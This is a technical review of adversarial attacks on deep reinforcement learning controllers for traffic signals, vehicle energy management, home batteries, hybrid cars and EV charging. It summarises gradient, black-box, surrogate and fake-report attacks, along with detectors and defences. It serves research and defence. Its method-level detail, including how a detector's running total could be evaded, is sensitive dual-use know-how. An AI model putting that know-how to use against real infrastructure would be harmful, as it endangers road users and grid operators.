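# Adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning in transport: what has been tested and what has not

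## Deep reinforcement learning in transport and how it can be attacked

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) does this with a neural network. Over the past decade engineers have proposed DRL for traffic signals, automated cars, hybrid powertrains, vehicle charging and taxi fleets. All of these involve a sequence of decisions, and the system is usually hard to model accurately, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems*. An adversarial attack on such a controller deliberately falsifies what it receives, learns from or does. Neural networks are vulnerable because they can be extremely sensitive to their inputs, so a change no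 person would notice may alter the decision.

### The control loop at one junction

Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, trained a controller for a real four-way junction on Kuwait's Second Ring Road. It was trained in a traffic simulator, using traffic volumes from the junction's underground sensors. At the start of each green phase, the controller receives an observation: the number of halted vehicles in each lane, their accumulated waiting time, which phase is green and how long it has been green. From this observation the policy, a small neural network, chooses an action, which is a green phase length between 15 and 60 seconds. The order of the phases and the three-second yellow are fixed, so an attacker who fools the network can waste green time but cannot show green to two crossing roads at the same time.

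The simulator then runs for the chosen time and returns a reward:

rₜ = 0.3 Nₜ − 0.3 Qₜ − 0.3 Wₜ/10

N is the number of vehicles that got through, Q is the number still queuing, and W is their accumulated waiting time. The penalties for Q and W are scaled by the number of lanes. Other designs are simpler, such as the one in *Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2021), where the reward is minus the total queue length.

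One reward on its own is a poor guide, because a long green that empties one road fills another. The learning algorithm therefore maximises the discounted return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Alsaqabi set it to 0.995, so a reward about 138 decisions away counts for half as much as an immediate one. At this junction, 138 decisions take between forty minutes and two and a half hours.

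Many attacks exploit the action-value function Q(s, a), which is the expected return if the controller takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. (Q here does not refer to the queue above.) A controller that knew the best possible Q could simply choose the action with the highest value in each state. An attacker therefore only has to shift the values enough for a different action to rank highest. The damage can also last beyond that decision, because a badly chosen green phase leaves queues that affect the next one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an attack's effect may take several steps to appear, which makes attacks harder to design and evaluate.

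In simulation, the Kuwaiti controller cut average delay by 46 per cent compared with fixed timing and by 34 per cent compared with a conventional controller that responds to queues. The gains held when Alsaqabi raised and lowered traffic demand by 15 per cent. The tests did not cover sensor failures or deliberately falsified data.

### The algorithms

A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a Q-value for each of a fixed set of actions, and the controller takes the action with the highest value. This suits discrete choices, such as which green phase comes next, which a DQN picks in *An Open-Source Framework for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2019). Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The algorithm draws its training examples at random from a store of past experience called the replay memory (see Haydari and Yilmaz's 2020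 survey, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Transportation Systems*), so anyone who can write to that memory can corrupt what the network learns.

Accelerations and steering angles are continuous, so the possible actions cannot all be listed. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) handles such actions with two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor outputs a single action, the critic estimates that action's value, and training adjusts the actor in the direction that raises the estimate. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also uses an actor and a critic, and has mostly the same applications. Its actor outputs a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action, and its objective rewards randomness, which keeps the controller trying alternatives during training.

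Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Alsaqabi used, adjusts the policy directly and works with both discrete and continuous actions. It collects a batch of decisions, estimates how much better or worse than expected each one turned out (its advantage), and makes the better ones more probable. *The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) gives the core of the objective as the advantage multiplied by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. A clipping rule removes any gain from changing that ratio beyond a set margin, 10 per cent in the Kuwaiti case, so the policy changes in small steps.

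As a road network grows, a single controller soon has too many combinations of signal phases to choose from. Ten signals with four phases each allow more than a million. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, each signal learns separately, using one of the algorithms above, and often receives its neighbours' phases and vehicle counts in its observation. Haydari and Yilmaz describe a difficulty with this approach: each signal's environment keeps changing while the others learn. Sharing observations also gives an attacker an opportunity, because a false count at one junction can enter the observation at the next.

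Designers can often choose whether an agent's actions are discrete or continuous. For example, they can build a traffic signal controller to set either a phase or a number of seconds. This makes attack results harder to compare, because a small disturbance either changes a DQN's action or has no effect on it, while it may shift a continuous action slightly.

### Where transport engineers use it

Traffic signals take up most of Haydari and Yilmaz's survey. In automated driving, the network decides, for example, when to change lane, merge or brake. Traffic smoothing is a related use, in which a few automated cars hold a steadier speed so that stop-and-go waves die out behind them. Signals and cars can also learn together. Alsaqabi describes a design by Berbar and colleagues in which one learner sets the approach speed of groups of automated vehicles and another controls the lights.

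DRL controls how a hybrid vehicle splits its power demand between battery and engine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Transportation Research* (2020), a review, cites at least seven papers on this kind of energy management, including one on a hybrid bus. *A review on reinforcement learning methods for mobility on demand systems* (2025) divides fleet operators' decisions into dispatch, which assigns vehicles to passengers, and rebalancing, which moves empty vehicles to where passengers will want them. For electric fleets, *Atomic Proximal Policy Optimization for Electric Robo-Taxi Dispatch and Charger Allocation* (2025) treats dispatch and charging together. *Resource-Oriented Optimization of Electric Vehicle Systems* (2025), a survey of charging and fleets, cites work that applies DRL to routing electric vehicles that must reach customers within set time windows.

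The harm an attacker can do varies a lot across these uses. A wrong acceleration can cause a collision within seconds, whereas a wrong dispatch makes somebody wait longer.

### Where an attacker can interfere

The loop offers six points of interference. The examples in the table are illustrations and not reported incidents.

| Point on the loop | What the attacker changes | At a traffic signal |
|---|---|---|
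| Observation | The numbers or image on their way into the network | A queue of 20 vehicles reads as 12 |
| Message | A report that someone else sends to the controller | A car states a position and speed it does not have |
| Surroundings | The real scene, which the sensors then measure correctly | Drivers stop on purpose in one lane |
| Action | The command between network and machine | The lamps receive 15 seconds instead of 50 |
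| Reward | The score during training | Queues on one road earn no penalty |
| Training data | Stored experience, or the simulator that produces it | Recorded traffic ties a rare pattern to a bad action |

Surveys divide the loop somewhat differently. Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort attacks by state, action, reward and model. Wu and colleagues use nearly the same four categories and find that most published attacks target the state. In transport, it is useful to separate messages from other observations because outsiders can attack through them. A controller that relies on V2I reports (messages from vehicles to roadside infrastructure) depends on unknown senders to report car positions accurately. The Kuwaiti design uses only sensors in the road, so no car can send it a false position, although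 someone with access to the sensors or their wiring still could.

A test-time attack targets a trained controller without changing its network. A training-time attack corrupts the data, rewards or model from which the controller learns, and its effect stays in the network after training. One form is the backdoor, a behaviour that the attacker plants during training and that appears only when the controller observes a chosen trigger.

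A white-box attack uses the victim's network weights or gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each input. A black-box attack uses neither. The attacker can instead query the victim and watch what it does, or train an imitation of it, called a surrogate model, and design the attack on that. Surrogates work because perturbations often transfer, meaning that an input that misleads one network tends to mislead others with the same task.

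Researchers limit the attacker with a perturbation budget, ε. If a queue of 40 vehicles corresponds to 1 on the network's input scale, ε = 0.05 lets the attacker add or remove up to two vehicles. The limit may apply to each input value separately or to the total change across all of them. If it applies to the total, the attacker can make the entire change to a single reading.

An attack is realizable if someone could make the perturbation physically or electronically outside the simulator. Keeping the perturbation within a small budget does not guarantee this. For example, a perturbation within the budget can produce a count of 3.4 halted vehicles, which no detector reports, or waiting time in an empty lane, where none builds up.

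### Victim, attacker and detector

Security papers use reinforcement learning in different ways, and their titles often don't make clear which. In some, the target of the attack is a learned controller that runs a traffic signal or a car. In others, reinforcement learning is used to search for the attack. For example, Sabounchi and Wei-Kocsis (2021), in *A Practical Adversarial Attack on Contingency Detection of Smart Energy Systems*, used DDPG to optimise how to deploy an attack on a simulated power grid. Reinforcement learning is also used for detection, where it learns when to raise an alarm about suspicious data.

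DRL can be both attacker and victim in the same experiment. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), one simulated robot learned to defeat another through its behaviour alone, using less than 3 per cent as many training steps as its victim. Because the victim was also a learned policy, the experiment shows a weakness of DRL controllers. Experiments that use DRL to attack another kind of system, or to detect attacks on a conventional controller, do not test whether DRL controllers are vulnerable.

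### The game-playing experiments of 2017

The first reports of these attacks appeared in early 2017 and involved agents that played video games. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, attacked DQN while it was still learning. A month later Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked policies that had already been trained. They trained agents on four Atari games using either DQN, TRPO (a forerunner of PPO) or A3C, an actor-critic method that runs many learners in parallel. Each network received the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. The attack used the gradients to work out whether to slightly brighten or darken each pixel.

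Changing each pixel by 0.001 lowered the score by half or more in many cases. All three algorithms were vulnerable, and DQN was generally the most vulnerable. The attack was weaker when Huang and colleagues computed the perturbations on a surrogate, and even weaker when the surrogate was trained with a different algorithm, but it still lowered scores significantly in most games.

Huang and colleagues also observed that the altered images become identical to the originals when converted to ordinary 8-bit encoding, and they offered this as proof that nobody could see the change. But a camera that delivers 8-bit images would also lose the change, so the attacker would have to write directly into the network's input. Their only suggestion for a physical attack was that paint on a road surface might confuse a car's lane following, and they did not test it.

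Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, tested one algorithm, A3C, on one game, Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected the agent, while crafted perturbations succeeded at far lower levels. Ordinary sensor noise may therefore never expose this weakness, and a controller that passes a noise test may still be vulnerable to attack.

Kos and Song then tested how often an attacker has to act. Perturbing every tenth frame had little effect. Perturbing frames only when the agent's value estimate was high, just before it was likely to score, was very effective, although about the same number of frames were altered per game (120 against 125). They also retrained the agent on perturbed images and found, in what they called a preliminary result, that it then withstood even larger perturbations than those used in retraining. Small changes to a single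 frame still caused abrupt changes in the retrained network's choice of action.

This work left open whether transport controllers are as easy to fool, since many receive a state vector of a few numbers instead of an image. Four images of 84 by 84 pixels make 28,224 inputs. In the linear approximation that Huang and colleagues used, the best perturbation shifts the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so thousands of changes too small to see add up to a large effect. With seven inputs, the sum has only seven terms, so one could reasonably have expected such a controller to be much harder to fool. However, each of the seven numbers may weigh heavily in the decision, and requiring changes to be too small to see makes little sense for a battery reading that no person looks at.

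In 2020, Wang and colleagues found little research on attacks against DRL in transport, especially on systems that don't use images as input, although earlier experiments on simulated physical control had used short state vectors. Their test case was an electric delivery vehicle with a small engine to recharge its battery. The vehicle sends seven numbers, including battery charge, distance travelled and position, to a DQN in the cloud, and the attacker sits between the vehicle and the DQN.

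## Altered vehicle and battery readings in energy management

The DQN in the delivery van does not switch the engine on and off itself. It adjusts one setting, the expected trip length, and a fixed rule does the rest. The rule starts the engine when the battery charge falls below a reference level:

reference charge = 100% × (1 − 0.9 × distance driven / expected trip length)

The factor 0.9 is there so that the van finishes its round with 10 per cent left. The rule caps the formula's result at 60 per cent, which avoids burning fuel on very short trips.

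Suppose the van has driven 40 miles and has 35 per cent of its charge left. If the expected trip length is 60 miles, the reference is 40 per cent and the engine runs. If it is 50 miles, the reference is 28 per cent and the engine stays off. An attacker can therefore cause two kinds of harm. Setting the expected trip length too high burns fuel for miles the van will never drive, and setting it too low can leave the van with an empty battery.

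The DQN can lower the setting by 5 or 10, leave it unchanged, or raise it by 5 or 10. Its seven inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, are the time travelled, the distance, the battery charge, the fuel used, two position coordinates and the current setting. The penalty for time spent below 10 per cent charge is 60 times the penalty for the same time with the engine running. Wang and colleagues trained the DQN on a simplified model of the van and 52 recorded delivery trips of 38 to 57 miles. They also ran the attacks on 52 recorded trips, apparently the same ones used in training.

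### Gradient attacks on seven numbers

The attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Huang and colleagues had used on Atari images. FGSM comes from image classification, where every image has a correct label. A DQN's inputs have no such label, so Wang and colleagues treat the action with the highest Q-value as the correct one. They convert the five Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function and define the loss J as minus the logarithm of that action's probability. Raising J lowers this probability until another action becomes the most probable.

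Let g be the gradient of J with respect to the seven inputs. For a small change δ to the observation s,

J(s + δ) ≈ J(s) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g₇δ₇

The attacker wants the largest possible sum within the budget. The best choice of δ depends on how the budget measures change, and there are three common measures. With d for the number of inputs, and d = 7 and ε = 0.05 in the worked column, they give:

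| Budget | Best change | Worked example | Approximate rise in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞: no input moves by more than ε | Every input moves by ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient (FGSM) | All seven inputs move by 0.05 | ε × sum of the absolute gradients |
| L2: the length of δ is at most ε√d | δ points along the gradient | δ has a length of about 0.13 | ε√d × length of g |
| L1: the absolute changes add up to at most εd | The input with the steepest gradient takes the whole change | One input moves by 0.35 | εd × largest absolute gradient |

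The three budgets are comparable because changing every input by exactly ε uses up each of them. In this approximation, the L1 attack raises J at least as much as the L2 attack, which raises it at least as much as FGSM. For example, if the gradient is 1 for the battery charge and 0.1 for each of the other inputs, FGSM raises J by 0.08, the L2 attack by 0.14 and the L1 attack by 0.35. The L1 attack raises J most because it changes only the battery charge, the input that affects J most.

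A network is not linear over a jump as large as 0.35, so the ranking still had to be tested experimentally. At most budgets, the L1 attack did lower the van's score the most. Wang and colleagues point out that it is also the easiest to detect. If 1 stands for a full battery, a 40 per cent charge would read as 75 or 5 per cent, which a simple comparison with the previous reading would catch. FGSM would move the same reading by only 5 percentage points.

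Even the smaller changes may not be possible in practice. Distance driven and fuel used never go down during a trip, but the three formulas allow false readings that do. They also allow values outside the range 0 to 1. The cloud service set one of the seven inputs, the expected trip length, and could therefore check it. An attacker who worked within these constraints would have fewer inputs to alter, and Wang and colleagues did not test how much damage such an attacker could still do.

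The study compared the attacks with two kinds of random noise. One randomly added or subtracted exactly ε on each input, and the other drew each change uniformly from between −ε and ε. All three gradient attacks did more damage than either kind of noise at the same ε, so having a short state vector did not protect this controller.

### Attacks without the network's weights

An attacker who cannot read the gradient can estimate it by finite differences. This means raising one input slightly, lowering it by the same amount, and dividing the difference in J by the distance between the two:

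gᵢ ≈ [J(s + ηeᵢ) − J(s − ηeᵢ)] / 2η

Here eᵢ changes only input i, and η was 0.0001. Each input takes two queries, so attacking the van's seven inputs takes 14 queries per decision. A grey image of 84 by 84 pixels would take 14,112. FGSM worked almost exactly as well with estimated gradients as with true ones. With so few inputs, keeping the weights secret gives little protection if the attacker can query the network freely.

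To compute J, the attacker needs each query to return the Q-values or the probabilities, but the van receives only a new trip length. Someone who only watches the messages therefore can't use this method.

An attacker who cannot query the victim can train a surrogate if they have the training environment, meaning the vehicle model and the trip records. Wang and colleagues tried two surrogates: another DQN with the victim's structure and training settings but different weights, and an implicit quantile network (IQN), which outputs samples of the return an action might bring and uses their average as the Q-value. Attacks using either surrogate were weaker than those using the victim's own gradients, but in most cases stronger than random noise. The DQN surrogate worked better than the IQN, as expected given its closer resemblance to the victim. Old trip logs are security-sensitive because they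 can help an attacker train a surrogate, though fleet operators may not think of them that way.

On one 40-mile trip that needed no fuel, the L2 attack with ε = 0.05 made the van burn 2.65 litres. On another trip, of 50 miles, that needed the engine near the end, FGSM with ε = 0.02 made the DQN lower the expected trip length when it should have raised it. At one moment, the Q-values clearly favoured lowering the setting by 10 under the true readings, but all five were nearly equal under the false ones.

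These trips are examples, so 2.65 litres is not a measure of the typical damage. Wang and colleagues compared the methods by their mean scores over all 52 trips, and warned that the attacks are not guaranteed to make every trip worse. One reason is that the attack pushes the DQN off its preferred action without choosing a replacement. Raising the setting by 5 instead of 10, for example, counts as a success but may do almost no damage. They suggested input monitoring and adversarial training as defences but tested neither.

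### The same problem in a building's battery

*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) attacks a controller that charges and discharges a home battery. The application is grid demand response, not transport, but the controller does a similar job to the van's, managing stored energy from a short list of numbers, and the experiments cover several things that the van study left out. The simulator, CityLearn, uses recorded data from California homes. The controller receives 31 inputs, including weather, prices, household load and battery charge, and makes one decision an hour for a year. Results are ratios to the same house without a controller, so 1 means no benefit. Without an attack, a PPO controller with 20 discrete actions reached 0.88 for electricity consumption.

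Two attacks in which any wrong action counted as a success changed about 99 per cent of this controller's decisions, but consumption rose only to 0.91 and 0.93. Most of the wrong actions were close to the right ones, such as charging slightly more than ideal.

Broda-Milian and colleagues then trained a second PPO agent to do as much harm as possible, and each hour altered the victim's inputs until it chose that agent's action. Consumption rose to 3.27. The attack needed perturbations about ten times as large, and it was obvious from the temperature readings, which were off by several degrees at every step.

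Their own method is a compromise. The attacker doesn't demand one particular action, only one that does the opposite of what the controller intended. Let zᵢ be the network's raw score for action i, called a logit, and y the action it originally preferred. An ordinary attack that accepts any wrong action pushes this difference below zero:

z_y − (highest zᵢ among all actions other than y)

The grouped loss restricts the comparison to a chosen group G:

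z_y − (highest zᵢ among the actions in G)

When the controller would charge, G contains all the discharge actions, and vice versa. Off-the-shelf attack software does not offer this loss, so Broda-Milian and colleagues get the same effect by adding a "bifurcation layer" to the attacker's copy of the network. The layer outputs two numbers, the highest logit among the charge actions and the highest among the discharge actions, so any error replaces charging with discharging or the reverse. The method also works on a SAC controller, whose action is a single number y that is positive for charging and negative for discharging. For this controller, the layer outputs y and −y.

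They combined this with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats FGSM in small steps, recalculating the gradient each time and bringing the result back within the budget. The figures below are for 100 steps with ε = 0.05. "Direct" means PGD without the extra layer.

| | SAC, direct | SAC, with layer | Discrete PPO, direct | Discrete PPO, with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity consumption | 1.02 | 1.24 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
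| Daily peak demand | 1.11 | 1.93 | 0.92 | 1.14 |
| Hours with charging and discharging reversed | 27% | 95.7% | 4.2% | 26.1% |

The attack left the house controlled by SAC worse off than one with no controller, while the discrete PPO controller kept a small part of its benefit. Nobody appears to have tried a grouped attack on the van, although its five actions also divide naturally into those that raise the trip length and those that lower it.

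Whether an attack with repeated steps looks more damaging than a single-step one can also depend on how damage is measured. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026), another grid study, compared FGSM and PGD on a DQN variant that regulates voltage in a network with twenty solar installations. FGSM lowered the average reward more, but PGD caused many more voltage violations, with perturbations less than half the size. An average score such as the one in the van study could hide a similar discrepancy.

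### Discrete actions, detection and retraining

SAC and the discrete PPO differ in both algorithm and type of action. To separate the two effects, Broda-Milian and colleagues trained a PPO with continuous actions and attacked all three controllers with a smaller budget. The consumption ratio rose by 0.025 for the discrete PPO, 0.104 for the continuous PPO and 0.085 for SAC. They conclude that discrete actions make a controller more robust whatever the algorithm, without worsening performance in normal operation, where the discrete PPO did about as well as SAC.

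I̶t is plausible, but the evidence is thinner than the conclusion.

The continuous PPO needed 80 times as many training episodes and a different reward, so the comparison isn't like for like. On one measure, the size of the swings in demand, the discrete PPO was affected slightly more than SAC (0.142 against 0.123). The van's DQN was vulnerable even though it also has discrete actions.

Broda-Milian and colleagues tested whether false readings could be detected when the attack was restricted. They limited ε to 0.03, left the clock and solar generation inputs unchanged, and kept every value between 0 and 1. The last restriction alone reduced the damage by more than a third, which suggests that attacks without it, like those on the van, may look stronger than they would be in practice. The restricted attack still raised the SAC controller's consumption by nearly 10 per cent. Maximum mean discrepancy,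 a statistical test that estimates whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution, did not distinguish the false readings from the true ones.

The same test detected the attack when applied to the changes from one hour to the next. Each false reading was plausible on its own, but the sequence fluctuated too much. Detection would be harder for a real operator, because the test compared a full year of false readings with the true readings for the same year. An operator has only past data for comparison and would want to detect an attack within hours.

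Broda-Milian and colleagues defended the controller with Alternating Training with Learned Adversary (ATLA), in which the controller and an attacking agent take turns training against each other. ATLA almost eliminated the damage from that kind of attacker and reduced the damage from every gradient attack they tried. But the retrained controller was worse at saving electricity in normal operation, and under the attacks that accept any wrong action, it still used more electricity than the ordinary controller. They therefore don't recommend ATLA for a home, though they think it could make sense for a large storage plant.

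*The ART of CityLearn* (Broda-Milian, 2024), the thesis behind the paper, suggests a reason for the loss of performance. The retrained controller relied more on the clock inputs, which the training attacker could not change, and less on the battery charge and household load, so it became robust partly by relying less on useful information. The thesis also found that using the controller's value estimates to choose when to attack, which had worked well in Pong, was hardly better than attacking at random moments.

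ATLA did better against an attacker without access to the weights. This "snooping" attacker records the controller's observations and actions, trains a network on them to imitate the controller, and computes FGSM perturbations on that network. The attack doesn't need queries, as finite differences do, or a training environment, as the van surrogates do. It needed an ε of about 0.13 to cancel the benefit of the discrete PPO and about 0.06 to cancel that of SAC. Both are well above the 0.03 at which attacks became statistically detectable. Random noise of up to 0.2 had no significant effect.

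### Hybrid cars

Yan and Sun (2024) simulated a Toyota Prius in *Constrained Optimal Fuel Consumption of HEV*. Their controller has only two inputs, battery charge and speed, and one continuous action, engine power. It uses a form of PPO that maximises reward while keeping a separate cost under a limit. The reward is minus the fuel burned, and the cost measures how far the battery charge strays outside an allowed band.

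This separation of reward and cost lets an attacker choose false readings that raise the reward, so that the car saves fuel by running its battery down too far. Anyone who watched only the fuel gauge would think the car was doing well. Yan and Sun call an attack effective if it increases the cost and stealthy if the reward does not fall. They have in mind an attacker who wants to manipulate a fuel consumption assessment.

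Their other attackers maximise the cost directly, add uniform random noise, or look for the reading that changes the controller's action probabilities the most. A variant of this last attacker acts only when the expected cost is already high. They also cite a limit on what one false reading can do:

increase in expected cost ≤ 2Kε (pC + γC/(1 − γ))

K is the policy's sensitivity to its input, p the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step, and C the largest cost of a single step. A less sensitive policy therefore has a lower upper bound on the damage. But total cost can never exceed C/(1 − γ), so in the worst case of p = 1 the formula gives a tighter bound only when Kε is below one half.

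Yan and Sun trained the controller in seven ways, most of them with an attacker present, and widened the perturbation range gradually to keep the controller from becoming too cautious early on. They report that six of the seven resulting controllers could still solve the fuel problem under perturbation. They tested the controllers on a single standard driving cycle of 10.93 km. They concede that deliberate attacks are far from today's situation, but would become possible if manufacturers moved the controller to the cloud, as in the van study.

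Little later work has tested attacks on DRL for powertrains. *Robustness Optimization of the Energy Management Strategy for a Fuel Cell Vehicle* (2025) and *On Optima Selection Strategies of Adversarial Swarm Learning for Energy Management* (2025) both use simulated opponents to tune a conventional controller that weighs electricity use against fuel use, though their titles suggest work of this kind on DRL.

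### Charging and vehicle-to-grid

Most recent security work on electric vehicle charging and vehicle-to-grid schemes, where parked cars feed power back to the grid, uses reinforcement learning to carry out attacks or detect them. There is little work on attacks against DRL schedulers.

In *Charging Ahead* (2024), a DRL agent learns to falsify the battery charge that an electric car reports to a charging station. Its reward is the power the car obtains, minus a penalty for large changes. A second DRL agent learns to detect the false reports. *Stealthy Shields* (2026) extends this approach to coordinated attacks and reports detection accuracies of 99.4 and 99.9 per cent for two versions of its detector. The researchers trained the detector on attacks they generated themselves, so its accuracy may not hold against an attacker that uses a different method. *Silent Threats Smart Shields* (2025)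 reports 96 to 97 per cent detection accuracy against attacks designed to be evasive.

*PHANTOM* (2025) attacks a network of charging stations with two cooperating agents, a DQN and a SAC. The DQN chooses which station to attack and for how long. The agents train on a neural model of the grid that obeys physical laws, which is meant to keep the attacks feasible. The target is a charging management system whose stations train a shared model, not a DRL controller.

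Some of these designs would still help someone attack a DRL controller. *Deceiving Flexibility* (2026), on vehicle-to-grid coordination, sorts cars into states by operating mode and battery charge. A compromised car may only move its reported state to a neighbouring one, which avoids the jumps between readings that gave away the attack on the home battery.

*Invisible Manipulation* (2024) tests an attack one step earlier, on the battery's sensor readings. Battery charge can't be measured directly, so software estimates it from quantities such as voltage and current. In a simulated microgrid, a DRL attacker learned to forge voltage and current readings that passed the system's error checks and made the estimate wrong. The van's DQN and the Prius controller both take battery charge as an input, so they would receive the false estimate as an apparently genuine reading.

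*DuMES* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the kind of scheduler that still needs such a test. It uses DRL to divide power among parked cars, based on electricity prices, renewable output, and the battery capacity, desired charge and departure time that each car or driver reports. Two safety layers correct its decisions, one to protect the batteries and one to smooth out peaks in power. Zhang and colleagues built these layers to guard against the mistakes a DRL agent makes while it explores. The layers would probably also limit the physical damage from false data, but they check the scheduler's actions, not whether its inputs are true. A driver could get power ahead of the other cars by reporting a false departure time, without hacking anything, and the resulting schedule could pass both safety checks.

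## Altered traffic counts and false vehicle reports at traffic signals

A traffic signal that relies on vehicles' own reports has the same weakness as the charging scheduler, because a driver may get ahead of others by lying. In the preprint *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) tested this at signals by simulating a DRL controller at a junction in Cologne. Reporting ten invented cars in each of two lanes roughly tripled the average wait, and the attacker needed to know almost nothing about the controller.

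Several earlier studies assumed a much more powerful attacker, who could set any of the controller's inputs to any value. Only someone who already had access to the signal's detectors or software could do that.

### Writing directly into the controller's inputs

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defense in Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL)-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, Haydari, Zhang and Chuah (2021) attacked several simulated DRL controllers at a single junction and in a network. In one threat model, the attacker adds small perturbations directly to the controller's input. In the other, the attacker sends false data through compromised vehicles or a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many vehicles.

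They used two attack methods, FGSM (as in the delivery van study) and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), each with and without access to the victim's weights. In JSMA, the attacker picks a wrong action for the controller to take and calculates how strongly changing each input would raise the output for that action and lower the outputs for the others. The attacker then changes only the inputs with the strongest effect.

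Congestion rose whether or not the attacker had access to the weights. In their 2022 project report, *Improving Security and User Privacy in Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers (TSC)*, Haydari and colleagues report that JSMA had to change at least 40 per cent of the inputs to mislead the controller. A single car can hardly affect that many of a junction's readings, but other attacks may need fewer changes. Haydari and colleagues chose the target action at random, and forcing one particular action is harder than forcing any wrong one, as the home battery experiments showed. An attacker who may change each input by a larger amount may also need to change fewer of them. The Cologne attack changed only two of 16 inputs.

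The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) fits attacks that alter traffic counts better than attacks that send false vehicle reports. FGSM raises some inputs and lowers others, but reports of nonexistent vehicles can only make a queue appear longer.

Haydari and colleagues also built a detector. Each false reading may differ too little from a true one to look odd, but the attacker has to keep sending them, so the detector adds up small oddities over time. The standard method of this kind is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

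Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ measures how unusual the observation at step t is, and the designer sets k slightly above the normal average of x. S keeps falling back to 0 in ordinary traffic but climbs under attack, and the detector raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. Suppose x normally averages 1, k is 1.2 and the threshold is 6. An attack that raises the average to 1.5 adds an average of 0.3 to S per decision and triggers the alarm after about 20 decisions, even if a single score of 1.5 is not unusual.

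Their final design uses a CUSUM-like rule and combines two sequential detectors with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal observations and reproduces abnormal ones poorly. It detected attacks better than the alternatives for every attack and controller they tried. However, neither FGSM nor JSMA is designed to evade a detector. An attacker who knew about the running total could keep the average score just below k, presumably doing less damage, or attack in short bursts.

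Li, Wang and colleagues, in *RobustLight* (2025), tried to repair the data instead of raising an alarm. They placed a diffusion model, which learns to turn noisy data back into clean data, in front of an existing signal controller. They tested it under several attacks and with missing data, and report that in the best case it improved recovery by 50.43 per cent over the baselines.

### Whole vehicles and critical moments

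Traffic counts are whole numbers, which is awkward for methods that look for the smallest possible change. Xu and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of controller in *Robustness analysis of discrete state-based reinforcement learning models in traffic signal control*. According to Saleh and colleagues, they used the Carlini–Wagner attack. In its general form, this attack looks for the change δ that minimises

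size of δ + c × max(0, z_y − highest z among the other actions)

As in the battery attack, z stands for the network's raw scores and y for the action it would normally take. The constant c is the weight the attacker gives to changing the action. The second term becomes zero once another action ranks first, so the search tends toward a change only just large enough to succeed.

If an input counts cars, or marks a stretch of road as empty or occupied, the attacker must round the calculated change to a whole number. A change of 0.3 of a car becomes either no car, which has no effect, or one car, which is more than three times the calculated change. Writing fractional cars into the network avoids the rounding but is not realizable. Saleh and colleagues classify the attack by Xu and colleagues as one that needs the victim's weights and alters the controller's internal state, rather than a message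 that somebody could send.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Black-Box Attack With Dynamic Threshold Against MARL-Based Traffic Signal Control System*, limited how often the attacker may act. Their victim was a simulated multi-agent DRL system controlling several junctions, and they had no access to its weights. A threshold that changes over time selects the critical states, those in which a false observation should cost the system the most reward, and the attacker leaves the rest alone. They report a significant drop in performance. Their proposed defence retrains the controllers on perturbed states while altering as few training samples as possible. (In another paper the same year, Ren and colleagues tampered with the reward.)

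The evidence on whether the timing of an attack matters is mixed. Timing made a large difference in Pong and almost none in the home battery. When Saleh and colleagues tried a version of the critical-state rule on their Cologne controller, the average wait was 5.2 seconds with ten fake vehicles per lane, about the same as without an attack.

This is weak evidence about the method of Ren and colleagues, though. The Cologne version attacked only when the attacker's surrogate gave the two best phases nearly equal scores, which happened in about 4 per cent of decisions. Near-ties are the easiest decisions to change, but a wrong choice is also likely to do the least harm there. Saleh and colleagues acknowledge that the rule would need a new threshold for each scenario and that they copied only the rule, not the complete attack.

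In *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, Stern and Kiani (2026) simulated four junctions in Hennepin County, Minnesota, each with its own DQN, using the county's traffic patterns. The inputs are counts of vehicles arriving and departing in each group of lanes. The attack, which uses no optimisation, draws a random number from a distribution with a mean between 1 and 5 and a standard deviation of 1, then adds its absolute value to the counts for one randomly chosen phase.

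More vehicles stood still as the mean increased. A fixed-time plan did worse than the DQNs in normal operation, but the attack had no effect on it because it uses no traffic data. The peak-hour results are hard to interpret because traffic was so heavy that every controller became unstable, with or without an attack.

Random noise worked here, although it had no significant effect on the home battery. One likely reason is that Stern and Kiani only added vehicles. They ruled out negative values because noise that goes both up and down partly cancels out. Their controllers may also have been fragile, since each trained for only 2,000 steps (ten episodes of 200), compared with 100,000 for the Cologne controller.

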